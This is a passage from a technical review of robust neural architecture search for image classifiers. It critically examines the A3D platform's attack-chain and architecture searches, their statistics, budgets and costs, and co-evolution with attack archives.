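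The training recipe can change the ranking too. In the AdvRush supplement, a stronger weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small during training) brought plain DARTS to 53.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD, ahead of RACL at 52.8% and RobNet-free at 50.4%. AdvRush still led with 54.6%. The networks also differ in size, so *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) changes the number of cells and channels in AdvRush and RACL to align their complexity.

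### Patterns in the architectures found

The best-known finding is that dense wiring improves robustness, and it comes mainly from RobNet. The DARTS-based searches cannot test it because their rules give every intermediate node exactly two inputs. NERO-Net allows much freer wiring, and its best network uses connections that skip past pooling layers. But its search space already resembles DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, and the search started from a network of that type.

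Findings on skip connections differ between papers. Ou and colleagues repeated their search four times and examined the ten best architectures from each run. Robust cells, which sit near the output, contained no skip connections, and accurate cells contained a few. The AdvRush cells also contain some, mixed with mostly separable convolutions. Mok and colleagues' failed variant, which optimised everything on PGD examples, produced cells full of skip connections, pooling and dilated convolutions. Differentiable searches are known to favour skip connections over convolutions, and adversarial training of the supernet may have made this worse. Skip connections could therefore be a symptom of a search that has gone wrong, and we can learn little from their number about whether they themselves help or harm robustness.

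The evidence on dilated convolutions is equally mixed. They dominate both the failed cells in the AdvRush supplement and the robust cells in ARNAS, the most robust network in the table. Position may explain the difference, since ARNAS uses them heavily only in the last third of the network, while the failed cells repeat throughout. Ou and colleagues argue that dilated convolutions help because they have fewer weights than separable convolutions, which makes it harder for a small change in the input to alter the output. In the DARTS search space, they have fewer weights mainly because the separable operation stacks two convolution layers and the dilated one has a single layer.

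That explanation also conflicts with RobNet's finding that networks with more convolutions were steadily more robust. Results also differ on how a network should distribute its capacity. ARNAS did better with fewer filters in the last stage, and Valentim and colleagues cite a study of wide residual networks that found benefits from a narrower, shallower last stage. In RobustART, Tang and colleagues found that a deeper last stage made networks more robust to attack. They used ImageNet and different families of networks, so both findings could be right in their own setting.

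The AdvRush supplement also tests the assumption behind NERO-Net, AdvRush and DSRNA that robustness after standard training carries over to adversarial training. Five networks found with different penalty strengths had FGSM accuracies from 47.5% to 56.6% after standard training. After adversarial training, their accuracies under 20-step PGD were all between 52.7% and 53.7%, and the network that had ranked first was fourth. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.1. The six networks from the failed variant score low on both, apart from one or two with respectable FGSM accuracy. Accuracy after standard training may therefore help to rule out bad architectures, but it does not identify the best of the good ones.

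## The A3D platform and the results of its two searches

A group at the Defense Innovation Institute of the Chinese Academy of Military Science in Beijing developed A3D. In March 2022, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2022) presented an early version, AAAD ("auto adversarial attack and defense"), in *Searching for Robust Neural Architectures via Comprehensive and Reliable Evaluation*. They objected that existing searches scored candidates on adversarial noise or a smoothness measure and ignored other kinds of noise. They also considered accuracy under FGSM or PGD unreliable, because the same networks rank differently under stronger attacks. A much larger version, named A3D, followed in January 2023, and a journal version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in January 2025.

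The numbers below come from the 2023 version unless credited to the 2022 one, and the two sets are not comparable. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.01, accuracy was between 75% and 82% on each of 15 networks in the 2022 version, and between 49% and 61% on each of 16 networks in the 2023 version. The networks are similar, so the test has almost certainly changed.

### Eight search methods

All of A3D's architecture searches use DARTS cells and the eight DARTS operations. The platform offers eight search methods, and any of them can work with any of the robustness scores. DARTS and four of its variants use gradient descent:

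- PC-DARTS sends only some of the channels on each connection through the candidate operations and passes the others on unchanged, which saves memory and time.
- NASP turns the continuous scores into a single choice of operation per connection before it computes each gradient, and applies the result to the continuous scores. It does not have to run all eight operations every time.
- FairDARTS gives every operation its own share between 0 and 1, so operations on a connection no longer compete.
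- SmoothDARTS trains the supernet's weights on slightly altered architecture scores.

FairDARTS and SmoothDARTS both address the weak point of DARTS, the jump from a blend of operations to a discrete network. FairDARTS adds a second term to the search loss:

$$L_{0-1} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\sigma(\alpha_i) - 0.5\big)^2$$

Here σ(α_i) is the share of operation i. A share of 0.5 contributes nothing to the sum, a share of 0.9 contributes −0.16, and a share of 0 or 1 contributes −0.25. Lowering the loss therefore pushes every operation towards being fully on or fully off, so removing the weak ones at the end changes little.

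SmoothDARTS updates the weights with the gradient of the training loss at α + δ, where α is the current set of scores and δ is a small change to it. The change can be random, or a few steps of gradient ascent can look for the δ that raises the loss most:

$$\delta^{n+1} = \mathcal{P}\big(\delta^n + \eta\,\nabla_{\delta} L_{train}(w, \alpha + \delta^n)\big)$$

This is PGD applied to the architecture scores instead of the pixels. Training makes the weights work across a neighbourhood of blends, which should include blends closer to the final discrete network.

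The remaining three methods do not use gradients on the architecture. Random search draws a population of cells, scores them all and keeps the best. A variant that needs less compute scores its random cells with weights taken from a supernet. Differential evolution creates new candidates by adding the difference between two members of the population to a third, and keeps each candidate that scores better than the one it would replace.

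### The search for an attack

An attack in A3D is a chain of up to three stages. Each stage has an operation (such as FGSM, PGD or MultiTargeted), a loss function, a magnitude and a number of steps, with at most 50 steps per stage. CAA, the earlier chain search, did not let the optimiser choose the loss. In the chains Sun and colleagues report, the magnitudes are all multiples of an eighth of the budget and the step counts are close to multiples of an eighth of 50, which is the grid CAA used. The 2022 version allowed any magnitude and any whole number of steps.

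Five optimisers can search this space. Local search starts from one random chain, makes random changes to it and continues from the best result. Particle swarm optimisation moves each of 20 candidates towards the best chain it has found and the best chain any candidate has found. Differential evolution works as it does in the architecture search. These three optimise only for low robust accuracy. Random search and NSGA-II also optimise for short running time, but Sun and colleagues pick the chain with the lowest robust accuracy and use time only to break ties.

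The population methods try about 100 chains (20 candidates over five rounds), while CAA tries roughly 420. They score each chain on 500 images, compared with CAA's 4,000. The search runs on a source model, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with PGD. Sun and colleagues then apply the chain unchanged to other defended networks to avoid a new search for each defence. An ℓ∞ search on CIFAR-10 took from 0.06 GPU days with random search to 0.97 with NSGA-II.

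Differential evolution found the strongest ℓ∞ chain, which runs MultiTargeted for six steps on the hinge loss, MultiTargeted for 31 steps on cross-entropy, and a momentum version of PGD for 19 steps on a third loss, each with a magnitude of 8/255. These magnitudes add up to 24/255, so the result stays within the 8/255 limit only if the platform clips the image after each stage, as CAA does.

On the source model, accuracy was 53.4% under a 50-step attack with the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss and 50.8% under the searched attack, a difference of 13 of the 500 test pictures. On a network defended by adversarial interpolation training, a 2019 method, accuracy was 62.0% under the CW attack and 36.6% under the searched attack. On a ResNet-18 defended by manifold regularization, accuracy under the searched attack was 5.0%. As with Yao and colleagues' A³, the large gains came on defences other than ordinary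 adversarial training.

### Chains that tie on the source model

The experiments with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 reveal a weakness of tuning on a single source model. The next table gives robust accuracy (%) on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The second column shows each defence's accuracy under the strongest of four hand-designed attacks against it.

| Defence | Best hand-designed | Local search | Particle swarm | Differential evolution | Random search | NSGA-II |
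|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training (source model) | 61.6 | 58.4 | 57.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| TRADES | 59.8 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Feature scattering | 73.6 | 55.4 | 54.0 | 57.2 | 57.6 | 54.2 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 74.2 | 52.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 | 66.8 | 51.2 |
| Manifold regularization | 75.8 | 33.4 | 27.0 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 26.2 |

The five searched chains differ by at most 0.8 points, or four images, on the source model, but by up to 44.6 points on manifold regularization. The source-model scores therefore gave the search no basis for picking the chain that would do better there.

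The loss paired with MultiTargeted may explain the failures. Local search, particle swarm and NSGA-II all ended up with MultiTargeted on either cross-entropy or the DLR loss. Differential evolution and random search, whose chains were the two that failed on the last two defences, ended up with MultiTargeted on the hinge loss. The ℓ∞ chain that did well on adversarial interpolation contains MultiTargeted on both hinge and cross-entropy. Running time does not explain the failures, since the chain from local search was faster than the one from differential evolution and left less than half as much accuracy on manifold regularization. One remedy would be to search on several source models with different kinds of defence, which would take proportionally more computation.

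Two of the hand-designed attacks in these ℓ2 tests appear to be implementations of the same 50-step momentum attack, yet one leaves the source model with 82.4% accuracy and the other with 61.6%. Cinà and colleagues found similar differences between software libraries. Comparing against a weak implementation makes any searched attack look stronger.

### What the searched attacks cost to run

The tables also list how long each attack takes, probably in seconds rather than the minutes stated in their captions. The ℓ2 chain found by the particle swarm has a listed time of 776 on the source model, and the whole search took 0.62 GPU days, or about 890 minutes. If the times were in minutes, the search could have run that chain only once, but it had to try about 100 chains on the same number of pictures. In seconds, the chain takes 13 minutes, which fits the search time.

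On seven defended networks for CIFAR-100, the ℓ∞ attack chain found by differential evolution left accuracy 1.0 to 2.0 points lower than the best hand-designed attack did, and took five to eight times as long as the 50-step CW attack. The chain's composition accounts for the extra time. If MultiTargeted computes a gradient for nine classes at each step, as in CAA, then 37 steps of it and 19 steps of the momentum attack need 352 gradient computations, about seven times the CW attack's 50.

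The ℓ∞ chain from NSGA-II has 38 steps and no MultiTargeted stage. It lowered accuracy by up to 1.4 points on the same seven networks and took 71% to 87% as long as the CW attack. The time saving is the more useful result for an architecture search, which has to repeat the attack for each candidate. However, the ℓ2 chain from NSGA-II took about ten times as long as the CW attack on the source model. The search could select such a slow chain because time was only a tie-breaker in the final choice.

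On 1,280 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack chain found by differential evolution beat the best hand-designed attack by 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points on four adversarially trained networks. Two other defences left almost no room for improvement because the CW attack had already reduced their accuracy to 0.0% and 0.6%. One of them, label smoothing, still had 53.2% accuracy under FGSM.

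None of these tables includes AutoAttack, the test that Croce and Hein recommend as a minimum. The appendix captions mention a comparison with APGD, AutoAttack's main component, but no column contains it, so it is unclear whether the searched attacks improve on the standard test or only on weaker attacks. The group did compare its attacks with AutoAttack in another paper, *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2022). There they also let the search choose how the stages connect, combined NSGA-II with local search, and scored candidates on a small, representative set of images. They claim more efficient attacks than AutoAttack and a search time of three GPU days, against 20 for CAA. However, Mao and colleagues reported three GPU days for CAA's own search, so the size of the saving depends on which measurement is used.

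The 2022 version tested its chains differently, on a randomly chosen architecture from the DARTS space. With a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), PGD with 150 steps fooled the network on 82.1% of pictures, while the best chain from a random search of 80 candidates fooled it on 99.4% with only four gradient computations. This gap is hard to believe, because PGD normally breaks almost every picture on a network with standard training at this budget. Sun and colleagues may have chosen a bad step size for PGD, or the changes from the chain's three stages may have added up to more than the limit, since the 2022 description does not mention clipping between stages. Either way, the gap is weak evidence for the value of searching.

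### How A3D trains and tests its architectures

Once a search has chosen its cells, A3D stacks 20 of them and trains the network from scratch for 50 epochs, with the same settings for every architecture. This training appears to be standard rather than adversarial, since the recipe lists an optimiser, a learning rate of 0.025 and a weight decay, but no adversarial examples. Sun and colleagues also say that they want to measure each architecture's intrinsic robustness, and most of the clean accuracies are between 91% and 94%, both of which suggest standard training.

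Fifty epochs is short compared with the 600 that Hosseini and colleagues used. The original DARTS cells reached 97.2% clean accuracy, whereas the network found by the 2022 version's own DARTS search for clean accuracy reached 94.5%. A ranking after 50 epochs may partly reflect which architectures learn fastest.

The attacks on these networks are also mild. Their ℓ∞ budget is 0.01 (about 2.6/255), about a third of the 8/255 used in most work on robust architectures and in A3D's own attack search. The strongest attacks in the main comparison run for seven steps, and again there is no AutoAttack figure. A3D's results are therefore not comparable with those of ARNAS or AdvRush, which come from adversarially trained networks at 8/255.

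The number of test pictures is another limit. Sun and colleagues appear to have attacked 500 pictures per network, since all but one of the attacked accuracies are multiples of 0.2%. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pictures is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which comes to 2.2 points for an accuracy of 53% on 500 pictures. Two networks tested on the same pictures can be compared somewhat more precisely than this, but a gap of two or three points still means little. *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (2023) treats scores from few pictures as cheap, less accurate estimates. It uses them to give a predictor of robust accuracy a first round of training, then corrects the predictor with scores from many pictures.

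The 2022 version defines robust accuracy as the share of pictures labelled correctly before the attack that the network still labels correctly afterwards. If the 2023 version kept this definition, its figures are slightly higher than they would be as a share of all test pictures. For a network with 92.7% clean accuracy, a robust accuracy of 53.0% would be 49.1% of all test pictures.

### Robustness to attacks

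Under these conditions, all 13 searched networks withstood seven-step PGD better than the three hand-designed ones. ResNet-18 kept 34.2% accuracy, DenseNet-121 31.6% and MobileNet-v2 25.6%. The table shows the searched networks. Each search was guided by either the loss on FGSM examples or the Jacobian norm. All figures are percentages.

| Search method | FGSM-guided: clean | FGSM-guided: PGD | Jacobian-guided: clean | Jacobian-guided: PGD |
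|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 92.9 | 38.8 | 89.1 | 51.2 |
| PC-DARTS | 91.4 | 43.8 | 88.0 | 46.6 |
| NASP | 93.4 | 44.4 | 93.7 | 40.0 |
| FairDARTS | 93.6 | 46.0 | 92.1 | 50.6 |
| SmoothDARTS | 92.7 | 53.0 | 94.0 | 42.2 |
| Random search | 88.6 | 43.6 | – | – |
| Random search, shared weights | 93.1 | 38.0 | – | – |
| Differential evolution | 92.3 | 45.2 | – | – |

The best network, from SmoothDARTS with FGSM, is 18.8 points ahead of ResNet-18, far more than sampling error could produce. It has 2.35 million parameters, while ResNet-18 has 11.2 million. MobileNet-v2 has almost the same number as the SmoothDARTS network and did worst, so size does not explain the lead. The SmoothDARTS network lost only one point of clean accuracy. Several others lost more, and the three with the lowest clean accuracy are all below 90%.

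Random search already achieves half of that lead, with 43.6% under PGD. Sun and colleagues use it as their baseline and conclude that both the gradient-based and the other methods find architectures more robust than this baseline. The PGD results only partly support this, since four of the other 12 searched networks did worse than random search, including DARTS guided by FGSM. The search space, with its cells and eight operations, may therefore account for a good part of the advantage over ResNet-18, whichever search method is used. Sun and colleagues did not vary the search space, and they list this among the platform's limitations.

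The effect of the guiding score depends on the search method. DARTS, PC-DARTS and FairDARTS did better with the Jacobian, by between 2.8 and 12.4 points, while NASP and SmoothDARTS did better with FGSM. Each result is a single number, with no measure of how much it varies across repeated searches. Liu and colleagues ran the original DARTS search four times and kept the best result because the outcome varied, so some of the reversals between methods may be due to chance.

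The 2022 version includes the same searches guided by clean accuracy alone, a useful control that the main 2023 comparison lacks. Under three-step PGD, the network that DARTS found this way had 39.4% accuracy, and the one it found with FGSM had 39.8%, a difference of two images. Adding FGSM improved accuracy by 1.8 points for PC-DARTS and 5.0 points for NASP. Among the searches compared with this control, those using natural noise gave the best result for all three methods, with accuracies of 43.6% to 44.6%.

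The last finding did not hold in the 2023 version. In 2022, Sun and colleagues made their natural noise by style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture. In 2023 they switched to corruptions such as snow. Of all the scores they compared for guiding the DARTS search, the one based on the new natural noise produced the network least robust to PGD. The attack and the test code had also changed, so it is not possible to tell which change made the difference.

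In the 2022 experiments, searches guided by attacks filled the cells with max pooling. The final networks performed badly, so Sun and colleagues had to limit each architecture to three max-pooling operations. In 2023 they counted the operations in the searched cells. The SmoothDARTS network had the most varied mix. DARTS with FGSM had the most separable convolutions and the random search with shared weights had the most skip connections, and both did poorly. They conclude that too much of any one operation harms robustness. This is plausible, but the evidence is about a dozen networks that also differ in other ways.

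### Robustness to natural and system noise

For natural noise, the search used pictures with added snow. The test covered seven corruptions, including snow, and appears to have used all 10,000 test pictures for each. The best searched network, from DARTS, averaged 87.2% accuracy across the seven, compared with 86.8% for DenseNet-121 and 86.0% for ResNet-18. Only two of the eight searched networks did better than DenseNet-121, and four did worse than ResNet-18. SmoothDARTS, which had found the best network under attack, produced one of the worst here, at 81.8%.

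Snow appears in both the search and the test, which favours the searched networks. Their biggest lead over DenseNet-121 on snow was 1.6 points. On the other six corruptions, the DARTS network leads by 0.3 points, about as much as a different random start in training might change the result.

The search may also have used versions of the test images. Sun and colleagues mention that one severity level of natural noise has only 10,000 images, which is the size of one level of CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted copies of the CIFAR-10 test images. If they searched with those files, they chose architectures using corrupted copies of the images on which they later tested them. The advantage would be small, because the final network learns its weights from scratch on training images and only the choice of operations could carry over. But the searched networks barely win the comparison, so even a small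 advantage could matter.

System noise is awkward to test on CIFAR-10, because its pictures are already 32 by 32 pixels and need no resizing. The 2022 version created the noise by decoding each picture to 16 by 16 pixels and enlarging it again. This keeps only a quarter of the pixels, so the score measured robustness to blur more than robustness to small software differences. The DARTS networks guided by the Jacobian and by system noise scored only 35.2% and 37.2% there.

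In the 2023 version, accuracies were between 81% and 88% under three combinations of decoding and resizing software. DenseNet-121 had the highest average, 86.8%, and the best searched network, from SmoothDARTS, averaged 86.7%. ResNet-18 reached 86.4%, ahead of six of the eight searched networks. FairDARTS beat DenseNet-121 by 0.7 points on one of the three combinations. Searching for robustness to system noise thus brought no overall gain, whereas Wang and colleagues had reduced the problem through training alone.

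### What the architecture searches cost

The choice of score affects the cost of a search as much as the choice of method does. These are the search times in GPU days, all on a single NVIDIA Titan graphics card:

| Search method | Natural noise | System noise | FGSM | PGD | Jacobian | Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PC-DARTS | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
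| NASP | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| SmoothDARTS | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.88 | 2.15 | 5.15 |
| FairDARTS | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 1.42 | 4.70 |
| Random search | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Random search, shared weights | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Differential evolution | 11 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |

Natural noise is the fastest score to compute for the gradient-based methods, though system noise ties with it for FairDARTS. Sun and colleagues explain that natural noise takes less time than system noise because one severity level has only 10,000 images. PGD takes about twice as long as FGSM for most of these methods and over four times as long for NASP. The smoothness measures are meant to take less time than attacks, but they do not always do so. With SmoothDARTS, the Jacobian took longer than PGD, and the Hessian nearly three times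 as long.

Differential evolution takes by far the most GPU time because it evaluates many separate candidates. With FGSM as the score, it needed 12 GPU days to find a network that kept 45.2% accuracy under PGD. Random search reached 43.6% in 1.15 days, so the extra 11 days led to only eight more pictures classified correctly. SmoothDARTS took 0.83 days and found the network that kept 53.0%.

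## Feeding each search's result into the other

Sun and colleagues describe A3D's attack search and architecture search as separate problems and link them through their results. An attack found by one becomes a robustness score for the other, and an architecture found by the other becomes a new source model for the attack search. Both searches serve a single aim, which is to find the architecture with the highest accuracy under the worst attack in a set 𝒜:

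$$\max_\alpha \; \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; Acc(w^*(\alpha), \alpha; a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_w \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(w, \alpha; x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here Acc is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly under attack a, and the condition on the right is adversarial training.

The problem has three nested levels. The outermost chooses an architecture, the middle one trains its weights so that the architecture can be judged, and the innermost attacks each image in the batch at every training step. Testing the trained network against 𝒜 requires another optimisation, because the worst attack differs from one trained network to the next.

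If each candidate trains for 50 epochs on 50,000 pictures with seven-step PGD, training takes eight passes through the network per picture per epoch, or 20 million in total. Trying 100 attack chains of 50 steps on 500 pictures adds another 2.5 million. For 1,000 candidates the total is 22.5 billion passes, the same number as standard training of 9,000 networks for 50 epochs each. Sharing weights between candidates removes most of the training, and tuning the attack on one source model removes most of the attack search. Both shortcuts replace the quantity in the formula with an estimate.

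The formula can also slightly overstate robustness, because an attacker can run every attack in 𝒜 on each picture, as AutoAttack does with its four. If the attacks break different pictures, accuracy falls below the minimum in the formula.

### Why alternating searches can cycle

The obvious procedure is to alternate, searching for the best attack on the current architecture, then for the best architecture under that attack, and so on. It can fail even with two architectures and two attacks. Suppose the accuracies, in per cent, are:

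| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture 1 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Architecture 2 | 42 | 48 | 42 |

If the procedure starts with architecture 1, the attack search picks attack 2, which lowers accuracy to 40%. The architecture search then picks architecture 2, which has 48% accuracy under attack 2. The attack search switches to attack 1, which lowers accuracy to 42%, and the architecture search returns to architecture 1, which has 50% accuracy under attack 1. These four steps then repeat forever. Each architecture search seems to gain eight points (from 40% to 48%, then from 42% to 50%), but the worst-case accuracy only alternates between 40% and 42%.

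Keeping a list of past attacks fixes this. The attack search adds each new attack to the list, and the architecture search maximises the lowest accuracy over the whole list. After the first round, the list holds attack 2 and the search picks architecture 2. After the second, the list holds both attacks. The lowest accuracy is then 40 for architecture 1 and 42 for architecture 2, so the search keeps architecture 2. The best attack on it is already in the list, so the procedure stops. If the set of attacks is finite and both searches are exact, the procedure always stops, because every round that continues must add a new attack. Real searches are approximate, so the procedure may stop too early if the attack search misses a stronger attack.

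Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, a survey of evolutionary methods, describe a related procedure called co-evolution. It keeps a population of attacks P_A and a population of defences P_D, and updates each against the other:

$$P_A^{t+1} = U_A(P_A^t; P_D^t), \qquad P_D^{t+1} = U_D(P_D^t; P_A^t)$$

A population can contain both attack 1 and attack 2, which would prevent the cycle above. But the update scores candidates only against the other side's current members, so an attack that selection has dropped can become useful again. An archive guards against losing such attacks, and Dong and colleagues mention archives as one way to preserve complementary candidates.

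### An architecture chosen under a searched attack

A3D's first joint experiment used plain random search to pick an architecture by its accuracy under a searched attack. Sun and colleagues compared this architecture with the one random search had picked using FGSM. The table gives the accuracy of both in per cent and, for reference, that of three networks from the separate searches and comparisons. The PGD, Carlini-Wagner and momentum attacks all have seven steps.

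| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Momentum | Searched attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, FGSM-guided | 88.6 | 54.2 | 43.6 | 44.6 | 43.4 | 41.6 |
| Random search, guided by searched attack | 83.0 | 55.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| SmoothDARTS, FGSM-guided | 92.7 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | – |
| FairDARTS, Jacobian-guided | 92.1 | 61.2 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 50.2 | – |
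| ResNet-18 | 93.6 | 51.4 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 30.6 |

Under the searched attack, the new architecture kept 49.4% accuracy, compared with 41.6% for the one from the FGSM-guided search. This gap of 7.8 points, or 39 of the 500 test pictures, has a standard error of about 3.1 points if the two figures are independent, so it is probably not due to which pictures Sun and colleagues used. The new architecture also did better by six to seven points under the PGD, Carlini-Wagner and momentum attacks, none of which guided either search, so its robustness is not limited to the attack used to select it.

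However, clean accuracy fell by 5.6 points, from 88.57% to 83.00%. This drop may also inflate the robust accuracies. If, as in the 2022 version, these are percentages of the pictures labelled correctly before the attack, the two networks withstand the searched attack on 36.8% and 41.0% of all pictures, and the gap shrinks to 4.2 points.

A more basic problem is that Sun and colleagues do not report the robustness of the architecture found by a random search guided by PGD. On the FGSM-guided network, accuracy was 10.6 points higher under FGSM than under seven-step PGD, while the searched attack lowered it by only 2.0 points more than PGD did. Most of the improvement may therefore come from replacing a one-step attack with any multi-step attack. The random search guided by PGD would have settled this, and it takes little longer than one guided by FGSM.

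Changing the search method worked at least as well as changing the attack. The SmoothDARTS network, guided only by FGSM, beat the attack-guided network by 2.4 points under PGD (only 12 images) and by 9.7 points in clean accuracy. FairDARTS guided by the Jacobian matched the attack-guided network's 50.6% under PGD without using any attack to score candidates. Both had clean accuracy above 92%. The joint experiment didn't test SmoothDARTS or FairDARTS guided by the searched attack, so it doesn't show whether the attack would have improved these better methods.

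### Attacks searched on more robust source models

The second joint experiment instead used models from the architecture searches to search for attacks. Sun and colleagues searched for an attack on each of three such source models, then tested each attack on five other networks. They conclude that a more robust source model tends to produce a stronger attack.

Their account of the source models is inconsistent. They state that robustness falls from DARTS guided by FGSM, to SmoothDARTS guided by the Jacobian, to FairDARTS guided by the Jacobian, but in their results accuracy under PGD rises in that order, from 38.8% to 42.2% to 50.6%. Their conclusion treats FairDARTS as the most robust, consistent with these results.

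The random search found the same attack on SmoothDARTS and FairDARTS, so the experiment compares only two attacks. The next table gives the accuracy (%) of the five test networks, all from FGSM-guided searches, under each attack. For comparison, the second column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the seven-step hand-designed attacks.

| Test network | Best hand-designed attack | Searched on DARTS | Searched on SmoothDARTS or FairDARTS |
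|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 43.4 | 44.4 | 43.2 |
| PC-DARTS | 43.2 | 43.0 | 42.2 |
| FairDARTS | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.2 |
| NASP | 43.3 | 42.6 | 42.4 |
| SmoothDARTS | 52.6 | 54.0 | 52.8 |

Moving to a more robust source model changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.2 points. The largest change is six pictures out of 500, well under the standard error of 2.2 points. Both attacks ran on the same pictures, but five small differences from one pair of attacks are still weak evidence. The identical result on SmoothDARTS and FairDARTS also counts against the claim, because these two source models are 8.4 points apart under PGD. A likely explanation is that the random search drew the same list of candidate chains each time and one of them happened to be best on both.

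Neither searched attack is clearly stronger than the hand-designed ones. The attack from the DARTS source is weaker than the best hand-designed attack on two networks, equal on one and stronger on two. The other is stronger on three, by at most 1.0 points, and slightly weaker on two. Both searched attacks run 19 steps, compared with seven for the attacks they roughly match. On the random-search network, both are also weaker than the searched attack from the first experiment, which left 41.6% accuracy.

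The joint experiments may have used a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual 8/255, rather than the 0.01 that Sun and colleagues state for tests of architectures. The largest magnitude in any of these chains is 0.00392, or 1/255, and the others are six or seven eighths of it. A later paper from the same group, *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation*, gives 1/255 for seven-step PGD and reports 25.8% accuracy for MobileNet-v2, close to A3D's 25.6%.

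### Closing the loop

The experiments ran each link between the searches once, and neither used the other's result. The architecture found in the first experiment never served as a source model in the second, whose source models came from searches guided by FGSM or the Jacobian. The 49.4% corresponds to the 48% that architecture 2 scores in the two-by-two example under the attack used to select it. Neither figure accounts for the attacker choosing a new attack in response, which lowers accuracy to 42% in the example.

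Continuing the loop need not take much compute. A3D's random search gives every candidate the same seven-step PGD training, regardless of which attack is later used to score it, so a new attack requires new tests but no new training. The difference between A3D's random-search times with PGD and with natural noise suggests that testing with seven-step PGD takes roughly 0.17 GPU days. Testing with a 19-step chain would then take about half a GPU day. Ten rounds, each adding an attack to an archive, would need about five GPU days of testing beyond the first search, plus the attack searches themselves, which can take as little as 0.06 days each with random search.

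Few studies seem to repeat both searches for several rounds on image classifiers. To introduce co-evolution, Dong and colleagues describe attackers that evolve against a changing group of software agents, and attack prompts that evolve while reinforcement learning updates the defending language model. They also mention an architecture search that reduces the number of computationally heavy robustness tests. The amount of testing is also the practical difficulty with an archive, since every candidate has to be tested against every attack in it.

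### Testing against many attacks with less compute

*Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (2023) addresses this difficulty with 11 fixed attacks. Five change a picture's hue, saturation, brightness, contrast or rotation. Another five are FGSM, PGD and momentum attacks under ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limits, and the last chains the five image changes with PGD. Each candidate gets a score for each attack and one for clean accuracy, and the search averages these 12 scores.

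The first saving comes from dropping scores that duplicate others. The researchers sampled five architectures from a trained supernet, computed the correlation between every pair of scores, and merged pairs above a threshold of about 0.7. For example, the clean score took over from saturation and rotation. If f₁ stands in for itself and for f₂ and f₃, its coefficient in the average is

$$k_1 = \frac{f_1 + f_2 + f_3}{f_1}$$

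so that k₁f₁ restores the sum of all three. Merging removed four of the 12 scores and cut the search from 2.5 to 1.5 GPU days. Five architectures are very few for this purpose. Two unrelated scores would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more on five networks about one time in ten, and with 66 pairs to compare, some pairs probably pass by chance.

The second saving is the predictor, a small neural network (the surrogate) that estimates the average score from a description of the architecture. It learns in three stages:

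1. The search scores 200 architectures on 100 pictures each and trains the surrogate on these rough results.
2. It scores a first population of 20 architectures on 5,000 pictures each and corrects the surrogate with them.
3. In each of 20 generations it produces 20 new architectures, ranks them with the surrogate, scores three on 5,000 pictures, and corrects the surrogate again.

With a surrogate, the search runs the precise test on only about 80 architectures instead of about 400. The time fell from 1.5 to 0.5 GPU days, and the final average was 71.8%, compared with 71.5% for the full search. On CIFAR-100 the result was 46.5%, barely above the 46.3% of P-DARTS, which does not take robustness into account.

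The same shortcuts could make an archive practical to compute, but the search optimises an average, not the worst case. In the two-by-two example both architectures average 45%, so the average gives no reason to prefer architecture 2. The final CIFAR-10 network has 92.3% clean accuracy and 12.5% under the chained attack, a gap that an average would not show, although 12.5% is still the highest of the 11 networks compared. Also, the surrogate learns to predict one fixed score. Adding a newly found attack to the archive would change that score, so the search would have to retest its earlier architectures and retrain the surrogate.

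### Learning the attack during training

Two methods from 2022 search for attacks at the innermost level of the joint problem. They leave the architecture fixed and replace the constant PGD settings in adversarial training with settings that change as the network learns.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *LAS-AT*, train a second network, the strategy network, alongside the classifier. For each picture it gives probabilities for three PGD settings: the perturbation budget (3 to 15 on the 0-to-255 scale), the step size (1 to 6) and the number of steps (3 to 15). Training samples one combination, runs PGD with it and updates the classifier on the result. With w for the classifier's weights and φ for the strategy network's, the objective is

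$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p(a|x;\phi)}\big[L_1 + 2L_2 + 4L_3\big]\Big]$$

L₁ is the classifier's loss on the attacked picture. L₂ and L₃ are the negative losses of the classifier after one more training step, on a fixed ten-step PGD attack and on the clean picture respectively. The strategy network therefore earns a high score for attacks that fool the current classifier and, once the classifier has trained on them, improve its performance on both PGD-attacked and clean pictures. The fixed attack in L₂ resembles an archive with a single entry, since it rewards the strategy network for keeping the classifier robust to ordinary PGD as the attack settings change.

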